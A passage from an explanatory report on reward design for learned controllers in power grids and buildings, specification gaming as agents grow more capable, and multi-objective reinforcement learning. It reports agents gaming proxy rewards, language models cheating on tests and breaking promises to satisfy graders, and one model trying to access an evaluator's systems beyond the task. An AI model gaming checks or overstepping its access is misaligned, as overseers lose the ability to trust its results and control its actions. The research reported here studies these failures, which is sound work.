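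EPRI counted more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage on the morning of the Iberian blackout, so the blackout was not a test of an AI controller. EPRI also noted that public reports did not document which decision-support tools the Spanish control room had.

Advice can still change how much margin a grid keeps. A more accurate solar forecast lets an operator hold fewer plants in reserve, much as a thermometer lets it load a line more heavily. Advice could also have helped in Spain, but only if it had come early. Albustami and Taha cite the panel's finding that manual voltage control was too slow to help in the last 38 seconds.

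Their own method uses a physical model of the grid to calculate whether the next event could push the voltage at any plant's protection past its threshold before other controls respond. In a simulated grid with 2,000 connection points that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, it flagged every event that led to a second trip within the time it examined. To use it on a real grid, operators would need to know each plant's protection settings, and even the panel could not obtain complete records for Spain.

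## What do learning controllers do with temperature limits in buildings?

Learned controllers mostly advise human operators on power grids, but they already run the heating and cooling in some buildings. They save energy partly by letting temperatures drift toward the edge of the permitted range. Whether temperatures stay within that range depends largely on how heavily the designers penalize the controller for leaving it.

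### The usual reward

Most designers want low energy use and comfortable rooms, so they combine the two in a single reward. A typical form, from a November review by Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, is

reward = −(a × energy cost) − (b × degrees outside the permitted band, added up over all rooms).

The weights a and b set how much each term counts. The discomfort term is zero inside the band and grows with each degree outside it.

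Suppose an office should be no warmer than 26°C, the outside air is 36°C, and each degree of cooling costs $0.40 an hour. The learning controller earns the highest reward by minimizing the energy cost plus the discomfort penalty.

| Office temperature | Energy cost per hour | Total with a $0.60 penalty per degree | Total with a $0.30 penalty per degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24°C | $4.80 | $4.80 | $4.80 |
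| 26°C | $4.00 | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| 27°C | $3.60 | $4.20 | $3.90 |
| 28°C | $3.20 | $4.40 | $3.80 |

Keeping the office at 24°C costs $0.80 an hour more than keeping it at 26°C and brings no extra reward. With the $0.60 penalty, the agent therefore settles at 26°C. With the $0.30 penalty, each further degree saves a net $0.10, so the agent would let the office warm up until the cooling was off. As with the city's power line, the penalty must exceed the saving. If the electricity price doubled in the afternoon, each degree would save $0.80, and the $0.60 penalty would be too low.

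Real rooms also fluctuate as the sun moves and people come and go. Suppose the agent can't predict these fluctuations and can only choose the temperature they vary around. Raising this target slightly saves energy all the time, but it adds to the penalty only while the room is above the limit. At the best target, the two effects balance:

share of time above the limit = energy saving per degree ÷ penalty per degree.

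With a saving of $0.40 and a penalty of $0.60 per degree, the office would be above 26°C two-thirds of the time. The penalty would have to be $8 per degree to reduce this to 5%. More precise control would make the violations smaller but no less frequent, because the agent would adjust its target to match.

### An office and a data center

*An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (Manjavacas, Campoy-Nieves and colleagues, 2024) tested three standard RL algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD3, in the building simulator Sinergym. The agents adjusted the thermostats every 15 minutes in a five-zone office and a two-zone data center. Each agent trained on 20 simulated years and then ran for another 20. The researchers gave energy and comfort equal weight and compared the agents with simple rules written for each building.

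The table shows the results in a hot climate. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Data center: score | Power (kW) | Time outside band | Office: score | Power (kW) | Time outside band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | −1.216 | 24.0 | 14.9% | −0.477 | 6.26 | 34.7% |
| Rules | −1.282 | 25.6 | 0.003% | −0.416 | 5.89 | 30.4% |
| SAC | −1.299 | 25.5 | 13.2% | −0.454 | 5.86 | 32.9% |
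| PPO | −1.363 | 26.9 | 6.7% | −0.470 | 5.95 | 33.8% |

In the data center, TD3 used 4% to 6% less power than the rule-based controller in all three climates tested. But it let the temperature leave the permitted band of 18 to 27°C 15% to 30% of the time, which the rule-based controller almost never did. The violations were small. In the hot climate, the temperature exceeded the upper limit by less than 0.7°C and never fell below the lower one. TD3 saved power by keeping the temperature close to 27°C, whereas the rule-based controller kept the building cooler.

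The published scores imply that TD3 gained more from saving power in the hot climate than it lost by breaking the temperature limits. The rule-based controller had almost no violations, so its score reflects power alone and implies that each kilowatt lowers the score by 0.05 points. TD3's power saving therefore added about 0.08 points, while its violations subtracted only about 0.015. By the same calculation, TD3 had a smaller discomfort penalty than SAC or PPO, which broke the limits less often but by more. Time outside the band overstates TD3's discomfort relative to theirs because it ignores the size of the violations.

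In the office, no agent beat the rule-based controller in any climate. SAC came closest, using slightly less power but spending more time outside the permitted temperature band. In a climate like New York's, it let the office get up to 1.6°C too warm and 2.4°C too cold. The band rose from 20–23.5°C to 23–26°C in June, and SAC adapted poorly, often leaving the office too cold in summer. This looks more like a failure to learn than a trade of comfort for energy savings, since overcooling wastes energy.

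The office rules were also an odd standard for comfort because they set the summer thermostats to between 26 and 29°C, although the upper limit of the permitted band was 26°C. This may explain much of the time that temperatures were outside the band under those rules.

Of the three learned controllers, those with better scores spent more time outside the temperature band in the data center in every climate, but generally less in the office. TD3 scored best of the three in the data center and worst in the office, so it isn't simply a stronger optimizer than the others. Saving power by breaking comfort limits also takes no skill, since in the cool climate an agent that chose the office's thermostat settings at random used 25% less power than the rules and was outside the band 63% of the time. A cleaner test of optimizer strength would train one algorithm for different lengths of time on the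 same reward and compare the violations at each stage.

Changing the weights had a clearer effect. Manjavacas and colleagues retrained the best agent for each building with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the weight on comfort. Violations fell most between 25% and 50%, and further increases generally helped less. In the cool climate, the office became more comfortable with hardly any extra power, but the trade-off between comfort and power was harder in the data center.

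In two of the six combinations of building and climate, a 100% weight on comfort led to slightly more violations than a 75% weight. The researchers tried weights in between, found nearly identical results and concluded that the agents had reached a physical limit. A higher penalty can't increase the equipment's cooling capacity.

### Eight houses with one outdoor unit

Rooms can also compete for the same equipment. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (August 2026) simulated eight small houses in Morocco as eight zones that share one outdoor heating and cooling unit. They trained PPO and SAC agents on a reward that adds up violations of the permitted 20 to 26°C band across all eight zones.

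| Controller | Energy per year (kWh) | Time with at least one zone outside the band |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 8,330 | 46.6% |
| PPO | 8,126 | 15.4% |
| SAC | 6,034 | 37.8% |

Both agents used less energy than the rule-based controller and did better on comfort, so a learned controller can save energy and also break temperature limits less often than the controller it replaces. However, the rule-based controller was easy to beat on comfort because it adjusted the thermostats only after a zone was more than half a degree outside the band. Ziadi and colleagues acknowledge that a well-tuned conventional controller would probably narrow the gap.

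The two agents also distributed discomfort differently. Under PPO, the median zone had 615 degree-hours of violation in the year (a degree-hour is 1°C outside the band for one hour). Under SAC, the median was 4,513, and Zone 6 reached 10,713. Under SAC, there were only about 3,300 hours when any zone was outside the band, so Zone 6 must have averaged more than 3°C outside it during its violations.

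Zone 6 holds up to eight people in 16 square meters, so it heats up quickly. Ziadi and colleagues conclude that SAC failed to anticipate this. The reward also penalized each degree of discomfort equally in every zone, so SAC had no added incentive to protect the worst one.

The study includes a mathematical safety certificate, but it applies to a different controller, a PPO agent retrained with 99% of the weight on comfort. The researchers estimated from simulated data that the next temperatures in two similar situations could differ by up to about 1°C. If every recorded temperature is at least that far inside the band, temperatures in similar situations should stay inside it too.

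This certificate doesn't cover the SAC agent that cut energy use by 27.6%. According to Ziadi and colleagues, putting more weight on energy moves a controller closer to the edges of the band and makes it harder to certify. The evidence for the certified agent is also incomplete, because the theorem requires recorded temperatures between about 21 and 25°C and the paper shows only that they stayed between 20 and 26°C. The method also relies on recorded conditions, so the certificate doesn't extend to a heat wave worse than any in the data.

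### How an average hides one hot room

Suppose a building has ten rooms that should stay at or below 26°C. In one case, only one room is too warm, but it is dangerously hot. In the other, all ten are slightly too warm.

| | One hot room | Ten slightly warm rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Temperatures | Nine at 24°C, one at 34°C | Ten at 26.8°C |
| Average temperature | 25°C | 26.8°C |
| Share of rooms within the limit | 90% | 0% |
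| Total degrees above the limit | 8 | 8 |
| Total of squared degrees above the limit | 64 | 6.4 |
| Hottest room | 34°C | 26.8°C |

The building with the dangerous room looks better on both average temperature and the share of rooms within the limit. The usual reward gives both buildings the same discomfort penalty because it adds up the degrees over the limit across all rooms. If the hot room costs more to cool than the others, an agent can therefore get a higher reward by leaving that room hot.

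Squaring the violations makes the hot room count ten times as much. But like the squared penalty for overloads, it can lead the controller to allow small violations everywhere. Neither total can replace a check on the hottest room.

Published results often rely on averages too. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Optimization for HVAC Systems in Multi-VAV Open Offices*, trained an agent for a simulated open-plan office with six zones. It cut heating and cooling energy by 37%, and temperatures were outside the allowed band for less than 1% of working hours, averaged over all six zones. That average could stay below 1% even if one zone was outside the band for nearly 6% of working hours, or almost half an hour a day, as long as the other five were always within it. The agent's reward penalized each zone's squared violations, which would discourage this, but the average alone can't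 rule it out.

### Controllers in working buildings

Most of the evidence comes from simulations. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite an earlier survey in which only 11% of RL studies on building control ran the controller in a real building. They also warn against comparing the reported savings, which range from 5–12% of heating energy to 20–70% of energy cost, because the studies use different baselines and measures.

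They describe a field trial in which Silvestri and colleagues ran a SAC agent in a real building for two months of a cooling season. The agent improved temperature control by 68% over the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The benefit was greater comfort rather than energy savings. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) lists several other deployments, including a 15,000-square-meter commercial building in Northern Europe where agents took over heating and cooling in 2020.

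Google has used learned controllers to cool data centres since at least 2018. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system that reads thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the results of possible actions and selects the one that uses the least energy within its safety limits. At launch, it improved the energy efficiency of cooling by 12% over the historical baseline. Nine months later, with far more training data, the improvement was around 30%.

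Google combined eight safeguards, which work together roughly as follows:

- The system rejects any action whose effects it can't predict with confidence.
- It checks each remaining action against limits set by the data center's operators, and the on-site controls then check it again.
- If monitoring detects a violation, control passes smoothly back to ordinary rules.
- Operators can take over at any time.

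Google also kept the system within a narrower operating range than necessary, giving up some savings, and planned to widen the range as the technology matured.

The improvement from 12% to 30% is evidence that a controller can get better at saving energy within limits that people set. Gamble and Gao give no temperatures, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from running closer to those limits. Some of the gain didn't require running closer to them. An operator reported that the system had learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than usual, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

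In the same year, another Google team tested a controller for the fans and water valves on a server floor. In *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, Lazic, Lu and colleagues say they aimed to run close to the upper limits on temperature and air pressure without exceeding them. The old controls managed each cooling unit separately. The new controller learned how the units affected each other and adjusted them together. This let the engineers, who decided how much margin to keep, choose less conservative targets. The controller's objective penalized temperatures on either side of the target, so letting the servers get warmer would have done little to improve its score.

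The team limited how far and how fast the controller could move each fan and valve, but set no hard limit on temperature, only a target with a penalty for missing it. A controller that learned from three hours of deliberate experimentation ran the floor for about 7% less than one that learned from a week of ordinary records. The comparison covered only periods when temperatures were within 0.25°C of the target, so the saving came from better data and not from running the servers hotter, which would have used up temperature margin.

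However, this controller regulated the median reading of each local group of sensors, to protect against sensor failures. If five sensors read 24, 24, 25, 25 and 35°C, the median is 25°C whether the last sensor has failed or a server is overheating. A separate alarm on the highest reading would alert staff in either case.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, adapted Google's earlier data-center method to two other sites with the building-equipment company Trane. One was a university campus and the other a complex with shops, apartments and a clinic. The reward counted only energy, and the designers kept 24 limits on temperatures and other readings separate from it. Every five minutes, the system considered 100,000 possible actions and discarded any that failed this test:

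predicted value + α × uncertainty in the prediction ≤ limit.

The uncertainty term is an automatic back-off. It shrinks as predictions improve, so a better predictor can run the plant closer to its limits.

The designers chose this method because they found it very hard to decide how much to penalize each violation. They also couldn't guarantee that future readings would stay within a hard limit, since the prediction might be wrong, and they accepted a small number of violations. The system ran on alternate days with Trane's existing controller and saved about 9% of the cooling plant's energy at the university and 13% at the other site. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), it met the comfort limits about as often as Trane's controller.

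The survey counts these trials as evidence for RL but excludes Google's data centers, because the controller described publicly might be predictive control instead. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at DeepMind or Google, call the data-center algorithm RL and describe it as similar to their own. Under either label, the controller predicts the effects of each action and, among the actions that pass the checks, picks the one predicted to use the least energy.

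### Comfort limits and safety limits

If an office reaches 26.5°C instead of 26°C, people may be slightly uncomfortable, and a designer can reasonably weigh that discomfort against energy use. Temperatures that damage equipment or endanger someone's health need stricter limits. Wang and colleagues set separate limits for comfort and equipment protection. Their agent paid a penalty when a zone left the comfort band of 71–74°F (about 22–23°C) during working hours. The equipment limit was a wider range of 60–90°F (about 16–32°C), which applied as a hard limit at all times. The agent could only switch each zone's thermostat between these two ranges, so it could not request 95°F. A zone could still get that hot if the cooling broke down.

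The Sinergym data center had only one temperature band, which the study calls a comfort range although it was chosen to protect the equipment. A 0.7°C violation might do no harm there, but the reward did not mark the temperature at which harm would begin. Manjavacas and colleagues suggest a more conservative controller than TD3 for buildings that must stay within a temperature range for safety.

Designers can also enforce a safety requirement outside the reward. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a simulated ventilation controller whose reward covers only temperature. Separate logic overrides any action that would raise carbon dioxide above 1,000 parts per million, so the agent can't exceed that limit to improve its score.

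A temperature that affects only comfort in one place can be unsafe in another. A bedroom at 31°C is unpleasant for most adults but can be dangerous for a frail patient. Lukewarm water is harmless in a swimming pool but can let dangerous bacteria grow in a hot-water tank. The usual reward counts a degree the same everywhere unless the designers give each place its own limit or weight.

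## What do specification-gaming experiments show as agents become more capable?

The building studies rarely changed a controller's strength while keeping its reward the same, so they can't show whether stronger controllers break more limits. In 2022 Pan and colleagues made this comparison in simulators and found that more capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward while producing a worse result. In later experiments, mostly with language models, more reinforcement learning often increased specification gaming, but some of the most capable recent models did less of it than the models they replaced.

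### Nine mismatched rewards

Pan and colleagues used four simulators: road traffic, a COVID epidemic, the blood glucose of a patient with diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. For each, they defined a true reward, representing what the designers want, and trained agents on proxies that differed from it. Some proxies weighted the right quantities incorrectly, some measured a different quantity, and others covered only part of the system.

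| Simulator | How the proxy differed from the true reward | Kind of mismatch | True reward as networks grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for acceleration | Weights | No harm |
| Traffic | Too small a penalty for lane changes | Weights | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Average speed in place of commute time | Quantity | Fell abruptly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Coverage | Fell abruptly |
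| COVID | Too small a penalty for illness | Weights | No harm |
| COVID | Political cost left out | Quantity | Fell abruptly |
| Riverraid | Too small a penalty for jerky movement | Weights | No harm |
| Riverraid | Survival with little shooting in place of game score | Quantity | No harm |
| Glucose | Health risk in place of treatment cost | Quantity | Fell without a sharp break |

The largest networks had between 100 and 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the simulator. Pan and colleagues also varied three other kinds of capability, each in one simulator. In Riverraid, longer training with the movement proxy raised both the proxy and true rewards at first, then lowered the true reward. The same proxy had done no harm as networks grew, so a proxy that is safe under one kind of improvement can still fail under another.

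Finer control over acceleration lowered the true reward in the traffic experiment, and more COVID testing lowered it slightly in the epidemic experiment. In both cases the proxy reward, which the agents were optimizing, stayed about the same. These results are weaker evidence that stronger optimizers do more harm, because better controls or information did not make the agents better at optimizing.

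### One car on the ramp

In the highway example, small networks slow the other cars slightly so the ramp car can merge. Larger networks stop the ramp car because that raises average speed, the proxy for short commutes.

Suppose there are 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, each with 10 km to go. The speeds below are invented, and the last row assumes the stopped car takes two hours to finish its trip.

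| What the ramp car does | Highway speed (km/h) | Ramp car's speed (km/h) | Average speed (km/h) | Average commute (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merges normally | 50 | 40 | 49.5 | 12.1 |
| Merges very slowly | 45 | 20 | 43.8 | 14.1 |
| Stops on the ramp | 60 | 0 | 57.1 | 15.2 |

By stopping the car on the ramp, the agent saves each of the 20 highway drivers two minutes, or 40 minutes in total, but delays the ramp driver by 105 minutes. Average speed doesn't reflect the length of this delay because a car's speed can't fall below zero. The stopped car lowers the sum of the speeds by 40 km/h however long it waits, while the other 20 cars raise it by 200 km/h.

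Rewarding a short average commute does not fully protect the ramp driver either. If that driver's trip took 30 minutes with the car stopped, instead of two hours, the average commute would fall to 11 minutes, and an agent trained on the true reward would also stop the car. Blocking the ramp worsens the average only if the ramp driver's trip takes more than 55 minutes. To protect that driver in every case, the designers would need to limit the longest trip.

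The middle row suggests why the change can be abrupt. Starting from a normal merge, slowing down a little makes the score worse, and only a full stop makes it better. The two-plant city had the same pattern when the operator could shut down the local plant. An agent that can represent only a few simple behaviors might never find the better-scoring one. Pan and colleagues didn't establish that this caused the abrupt change.

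An abrupt change is dangerous because tests on smaller agents don't reveal it beforehand. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a small, trusted agent. In the highway example, their best detector gave a bad agent a higher suspicion score than an acceptable one 71% of the time, and the other two detectors did little better than chance.

The trade is even easier to make when the score covers only part of the network. If the score counted only cars on the highway, stopping the ramp car would raise it from 50 to 60 km/h, and the ramp car's delay would not count against it. Pan and colleagues point out that a city that monitors speeds only on its highways could push congestion onto local streets. The security check in Spain similarly missed the voltage at individual plants, although no optimizer was exploiting that gap.

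### Why a good proxy stops working

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) used the same traffic simulator to compare agents with a model of ordinary human driving. Human-like driving scored a true reward of −2.28 (in thousands), compared with −57.38 for an agent trained on average speed and −0.93 for one trained on the true reward. Strong optimization therefore beat human-like driving when the reward was right. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes the same blocked ramp, but it reused the same simulator and settings.

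Average speed is a sensible proxy for commute time with human drivers, because faster driving usually means shorter commutes. But people hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so their driving gives no evidence about whether the proxy holds when a car does. An optimizer can reach that situation, and then higher average speed no longer goes with shorter commutes.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained agents on the proxy minus a penalty for entering situations that are rare in human driving. In their theory, the penalty's strength is proportional to √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under human driving. The penalty is about half as strong at a correlation of 0.9 as at 0.5. The best such agent earned −1.15, twice as good as human-like driving. However, the researchers used the true reward to find the best penalty strength, which a designer with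 only the proxy couldn't do.

### When capability did no harm

Larger networks did harm under only one of the four proxies with the wrong weights, but under four of the five that measured a different quantity or covered only part of the system. Nine cases are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the theorem that optimization drives whatever the score omits to its minimum. A proxy with the wrong weights omits nothing, so the agent still has some reason to protect everything the designers care about.

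Pan and colleagues also found no gaming when the two rewards were highly correlated, and the most gaming when they were negatively correlated. A moderately positive correlation was not enough to prevent it.

In Riverraid, better steering raised both rewards. Agents with larger networks steered better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which earned game points even though the proxy discouraged shooting. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting.

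Two of the five harmful cases depend on whose interests the true reward represents. In the epidemic simulator, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. The true reward fell because early restrictions are unpopular. In the glucose simulator, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. Pan and colleagues assumed prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, so preventing one visit is worth about 4,200 units.

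Laidlaw and colleagues reversed these roles, making health the true reward and putting the cost of insulin in the proxy. An agent trained on that proxy did far worse for the patient than the baseline treatment. Most people would readily call this a failure, whereas a patient might well choose to pay for the extra insulin in the original version.

### A robot that hides dirt

A simpler experiment isolates the gap between what a sensor reads and what it is meant to measure. In Osei (2026), *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, a robot moves around a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The proxy counts the squares that don't look dirty, while the true reward counts only the dirt that reaches the bin. The robot can carry dirt to the bin, but it can also cover it with a rug.

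An agent trained on the proxy scored 23 out of a possible 24 and delivered nothing. Osei then used constrained learning, which penalizes unwanted behavior. The agent lost two points each time it covered dirt with the rug, and two more if it was still carrying dirt at the end. Covering a patch gained only one point, so it now led to a net loss. The new agent also scored 23, but it never used the rug and delivered two of the four patches.

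In addition to receiving the penalty, the second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. The demonstrations were an important part of the remedy. In an earlier version, the program gradually overwrote them, and the agent's deliveries fell back toward zero even with the penalty.

Osei also proved that, in this grid,

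gain in the sensor's score = patches delivered + patches hidden or left undelivered.

If designers cap the last term at K, the robot must deliver at least the gain in the score minus K. The second agent's measured score gain was 3, made up of 2 patches delivered and 1 from the last term. The agent never covered any dirt, so the 1 must be a patch that it picked up but didn't deliver, although Osei describes the final policy as free of this behavior.

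The proof works because every patch the robot deals with is eventually delivered, covered or held. The designers of a grid controller would need an equally complete list of the ways to game its score. The experiment shows that gaming can arise without encouragement, but it doesn't show that stronger agents game more, because it used only one layout and one size of network.

### Does the trend hold in current models?

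Most of the recent measurements involve language models that write code or use software tools. In these tests, gaming usually means passing an automated check without completing the intended task.

The clearest support for a rising trend in specification gaming comes from comparing versions of the same model. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In one task, a sales agent could meet its quota only by recording invalid sales. The rate of gaming rose in every pair, by 32% to 170% relative to the earlier model. Part of the increase may reflect greater competence, since some earlier models couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat. Letting models reason for longer also raised the rate, but only weakly.

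In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from one training run, without its safety training, and taught them different beliefs about what their grader rewarded. A late version broke an explicit promise 87% of the time when taught that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when taught that it rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%.

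Comparisons between released models are much less consistent. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models programming tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so models could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of one set of tasks.

*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined tasks that more recent models had passed on a software benchmark, looking for evidence of deliberate cheating, such as copying the solution from the project's history. It found that cheating rose and then fell steeply.

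| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Newest model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

The test conditions differed between models, and a model that stops cheating may fail a task and drop out of the count. Such dropouts explain little of the fall in Anthropic's cheating rate, which still fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both Fable models passed. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate it had detected in any public model under its standard setup.

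Other studies find no overall trend. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tested tried to cheat on some cybersecurity tasks, with no clear relationship between cheating and capability. AISI concludes that training methods matter a great deal. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) find no significant change in gaming over time on a fixed set of programming problems, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They cannot rule out that gaming has moved to harder tasks.

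A more capable model can solve more tasks honestly, so it may game them less until someone gives it harder ones. There is some evidence for this explanation. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) found that most of the models it tested gamed more as tasks got harder. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two models that had stopped gaming during training resumed sooner when researchers limited how much they could learn from correct answers. With easier tasks, one of them never resumed. Similarly, overloads on the Texas grid persist where no available plant can relieve the line at an acceptable price.

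*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write whole programs and compared their results on visible and hidden tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two, but among the worst runs the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in program size. The gap includes ordinary mistakes as well as gaming, so it may exaggerate the advantage of stronger models.

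Increasing model size alone does not eliminate reward hacking. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), larger models gamed their reward less, but the largest still did so 11.9% of the time under the better of two reward designs. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models of all three sizes learned to exploit a weak automated judge, although stronger judges preferred the larger models' answers.

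The trend Pan and colleagues found has therefore held better for training on a flawed reward than for capability in general. Comparing released models can't isolate the effect of capability, because the models also differ in how their developers trained them not to cheat. Instructions also have a large effect. Zhong and colleagues cut GPT-5's cheating on one set of tasks from 92% to 1% by telling it to stop and report faulty tests.

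Abrupt changes also look less universal than they did in 2022. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that gaming emerged gradually during training, at times that varied with the flaw in the reward. *SimHack* (2026) predicts when detectable gaming will begin, and its predictions remained accurate when researchers changed the model's size or learning rate. If similar methods worked for physical controllers, engineers might get the warning that was missing in the highway example.

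### From simulators to physical plant

These experiments show that a learned controller can find a harmful strategy that its designers did not anticipate. They are much weaker evidence of how often this would happen in a power grid or a building. The agents in the traffic simulator had no hard limit on waiting time and no operator to notice a blocked ramp, whereas Google's data-center controller worked within limits that its reward could not override.

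Simulators can also mislead by containing errors or by leaving out real dangers. The agent that froze its plane in Riverraid exploited a software bug that no real aircraft has. A building simulator might contain similar errors, and an agent that learned to exploit them could behave badly in the real building. The OPA grid model has the second problem, since it leaves out voltage.

The language-model results apply most directly to agents that can change software. A dispatch program that only sets plant output can't copy an answer or edit its own tests, but an agent that maintains the program might be able to. In one AISI evaluation, a configuration error had made the task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, but AISI's security stopped it. The attempt resembles Marklund and colleagues' hypothetical grid agent, which loosens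 safety thresholds to improve its score.

The glucose simulator may be the most useful example for physical systems, because small changes in its inputs accumulate. Laidlaw and colleagues describe an agent that usually gave only slightly less insulin than the baseline treatment, yet left the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. A controller that slightly reduces the heat to a room every hour could similarly leave the room far too cold. Each action would look normal on its own, so engineers also need to check the resulting temperature or glucose level.

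Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill (2026), in *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?*, had a language model write control programs for three of Pan and colleagues' simulators. The programs outperformed a standard reinforcement learning algorithm in traffic and glucose control, but the study didn't measure gaming. Repeating it with a series of stronger language models, and recording both the proxy and the true reward, would be a more current test of whether better optimizers still block the ramp.

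## Can multi-objective learning stop a local limit from being traded away?

Multi-objective reinforcement learning can stop an agent from trading away a local limit, but whether it does depends on the rule designers choose for combining the objectives' scores. Even when the limit has its own score, many common rules let a large enough gain elsewhere outweigh a violation.

### Separate scores and exchange rates

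An ordinary RL agent receives one number as its reward. In multi-objective RL, it receives a vector with one number for each objective. A heating controller might receive one number for money saved and one for each room's temperature. The agent learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and every policy has its own score for each objective.

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of policies that no other policy dominates. Moving along the front improves one objective only by worsening another, so designers still have to choose a policy.

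They usually decide with a weighted sum:

total = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + …

In a weighted sum, one unit of the second score is worth w₂/w₁ units of the first, however little of the second remains. The usual building reward has this form, which is why the office got too warm when the discomfort penalty was small.

A weighted sum can also miss a balanced policy completely. Suppose a house has a spare room that should stay at 12°C or above and a boiler that wastes fuel at part load. The controller can choose among three policies, and it scores each by adding the money saved to a fixed value for each degree in the room.

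| Heating in the spare room | Saved per day | Temperature | Total at $0.50 per degree | Total at $1 per degree | Total at $2 per degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | $10 | 8°C | 14 | 18 | 26 |
| Half | $4 | 12°C | 10 | 16 | 28 |
| Full | $0 | 18°C | 9 | 18 | 36 |

Half heating is on the Pareto front and is the cheapest policy that keeps the room at 12°C, but the controller never selects it. Below $1 per degree, the controller turns the heating off, and above $1 it heats the room fully. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) give the general result in *Scalar reward is not enough*. No linear weighting makes a policy optimal if it lies where the Pareto front curves inward.

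### Ranking limits and protecting the worst score

Lexicographic ordering ranks the objectives instead of weighting them. Policies are compared on the most important objective, and the next one is used only to break ties. Designers usually add a threshold above which the top objective earns no further credit. With a threshold of 12°C, turning the heating off ranks last, half and full heating tie, and half heating ranks first because it saves $4. Half heating would still rank first if turning the heating off saved $1,000, so the threshold works as a hard limit. *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important* lists this combination of a minimum for one objective and maximization of another as a standard option.

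Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent a lexicographic ordering. If even a tiny shortfall must outweigh any saving, no finite penalty per degree is large enough. But for a short list of known policies, a finite penalty can lead to the same choice as the ordering. Charging more than $1.50 for each degree below 12°C, with no credit for degrees above it, also makes half heating the best choice. That penalty would have to rise if turning the heating off saved more.

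A strict ranking has its own problems. On a night when the boiler can't reach 12°C, the controller would spend any amount of money to gain a hundredth of a degree. Ranking many local limits is also awkward, because if one power line ranks above another, the agent would badly overload the lower-ranked line to relieve the other slightly. Designers could avoid this by making the largest violation on any line the top-ranked objective.

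Maximin judges each policy by its worst score. The scores need a common scale, so suppose that a dollar saved counts the same as a degree above 8°C. Turning the heating off then scores 10 for savings and 0 for warmth, full heating scores 0 and 10, and half heating scores 4 and 4. Maximin picks half heating because its worst score is 4, while the worst score of each other policy is 0. But maximin ignores every score except the worst, so it would accept large losses in the other scores to raise the worst one slightly.

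A concave function is a compromise because it gives less credit for each additional unit. If the controller adds the square roots of the scores, half heating gets 4 and the other policies get about 3.2. Newman and colleagues' risk-averse forest designs worked in a similar way, by making large fires count for more. However, the controller would still trade the limit away if turning the heating off saved more than $16 a day, because that policy's total would then exceed 4.

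With logarithms instead of square roots, the total falls without bound as the room approaches 8°C, so no saving can offset reaching that temperature. But a policy that held the room at 8.1°C would still score higher than half heating if it saved more than $160 a day. Concave functions therefore protect a limit most reliably when designers make the loss unbounded at the limit itself, here 12°C.

### A penalty that adjusts itself

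Another approach keeps one reward and adds a budget for violations. A constrained Markov decision process gives the agent a reward and a separate cost at each step, such as the size of an overload. The agent's task is to

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

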